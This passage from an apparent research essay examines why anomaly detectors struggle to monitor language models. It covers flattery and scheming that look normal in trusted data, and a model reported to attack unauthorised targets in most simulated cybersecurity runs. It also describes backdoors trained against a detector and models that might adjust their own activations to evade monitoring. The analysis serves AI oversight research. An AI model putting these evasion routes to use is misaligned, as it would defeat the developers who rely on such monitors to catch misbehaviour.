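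This is reassuring about occasional contamination, but reviewers can check only whether an answer looks right. If a model flatters its users in nearly all the trusted transcripts, and reviewers like the results, the detector will treat flattery as normal. A scheming model poses the same difficulty, because its good behaviour in the trusted cases already comes from a plan to gain trust. A detector might notice when the model changes course, but not the plan itself. The assumption is reasonable for a backdoor absent from a carefully checked set, but it fails for a fault present throughout the set.

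### Harm that is common or looks normal

Anomaly detectors raise a larger share of false alarms when misbehaviour is rare, but they also need it to be rare so that it stands out from normal behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 attacked unauthorised targets in 60% of its simulated cybersecurity challenges, so a detector that used those runs as its baseline would not have flagged an attack as unusual. Developers can easily find misbehaviour that common by reading transcripts, so they have less need of an anomaly detector for it.

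Unusual inputs can also be harmless, as they were on networks, and people constantly bring language models new subjects, languages and kinds of task. One of EleutherAI's tasks happens to include a harmless change of this kind. In a set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy, trusted questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The detectors averaged only 0.52 on this task with Mistral, perhaps because the switch from true to false masked the difference between Alice and Bob.

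Mechanistic detection was meant to close the semantic gap by flagging only actions produced for unusual reasons. But a good action can also be produced for an unusual reason, such as a new way to solve a maths problem. Someone still has to work out what each alarm means, and for a large model that may take more expertise than reading a network log.

### A model that shapes its own signals

A network intruder can imitate normal traffic but does not normally control the equipment that logs it. A misbehaving model produces both the harmful output and the activations that the detector measures. If the model can recognise that it is under observation, it may be able to adjust those activations to some extent. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* cites 2025 work by McGuinness and colleagues on models that may manipulate their activations to evade monitoring.

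Developers can train models to do this, as Keenan and colleagues did for their hardest test. Their own detector was unaffected, but they had trained the model only against the Mahalanobis detector. Carlini and Wagner's study suggests that this test is not enough, and that Keenan and colleagues' detector also needs to be tested against a backdoor trained so that its loss rises and falls with the losses on trusted examples.

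Johnston and colleagues propose using anomaly detection during training, so that developers can investigate or discard suspicious episodes. As with any monitor used in training, this could teach the model to evade the detector. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the detector out of training and using it only to decide what to investigate. But they will presumably retrain or replace a model that sets off alarms, and if they keep doing so until the alarms stop, the resulting model may behave well, or it may misbehave in ways the detector can't catch.
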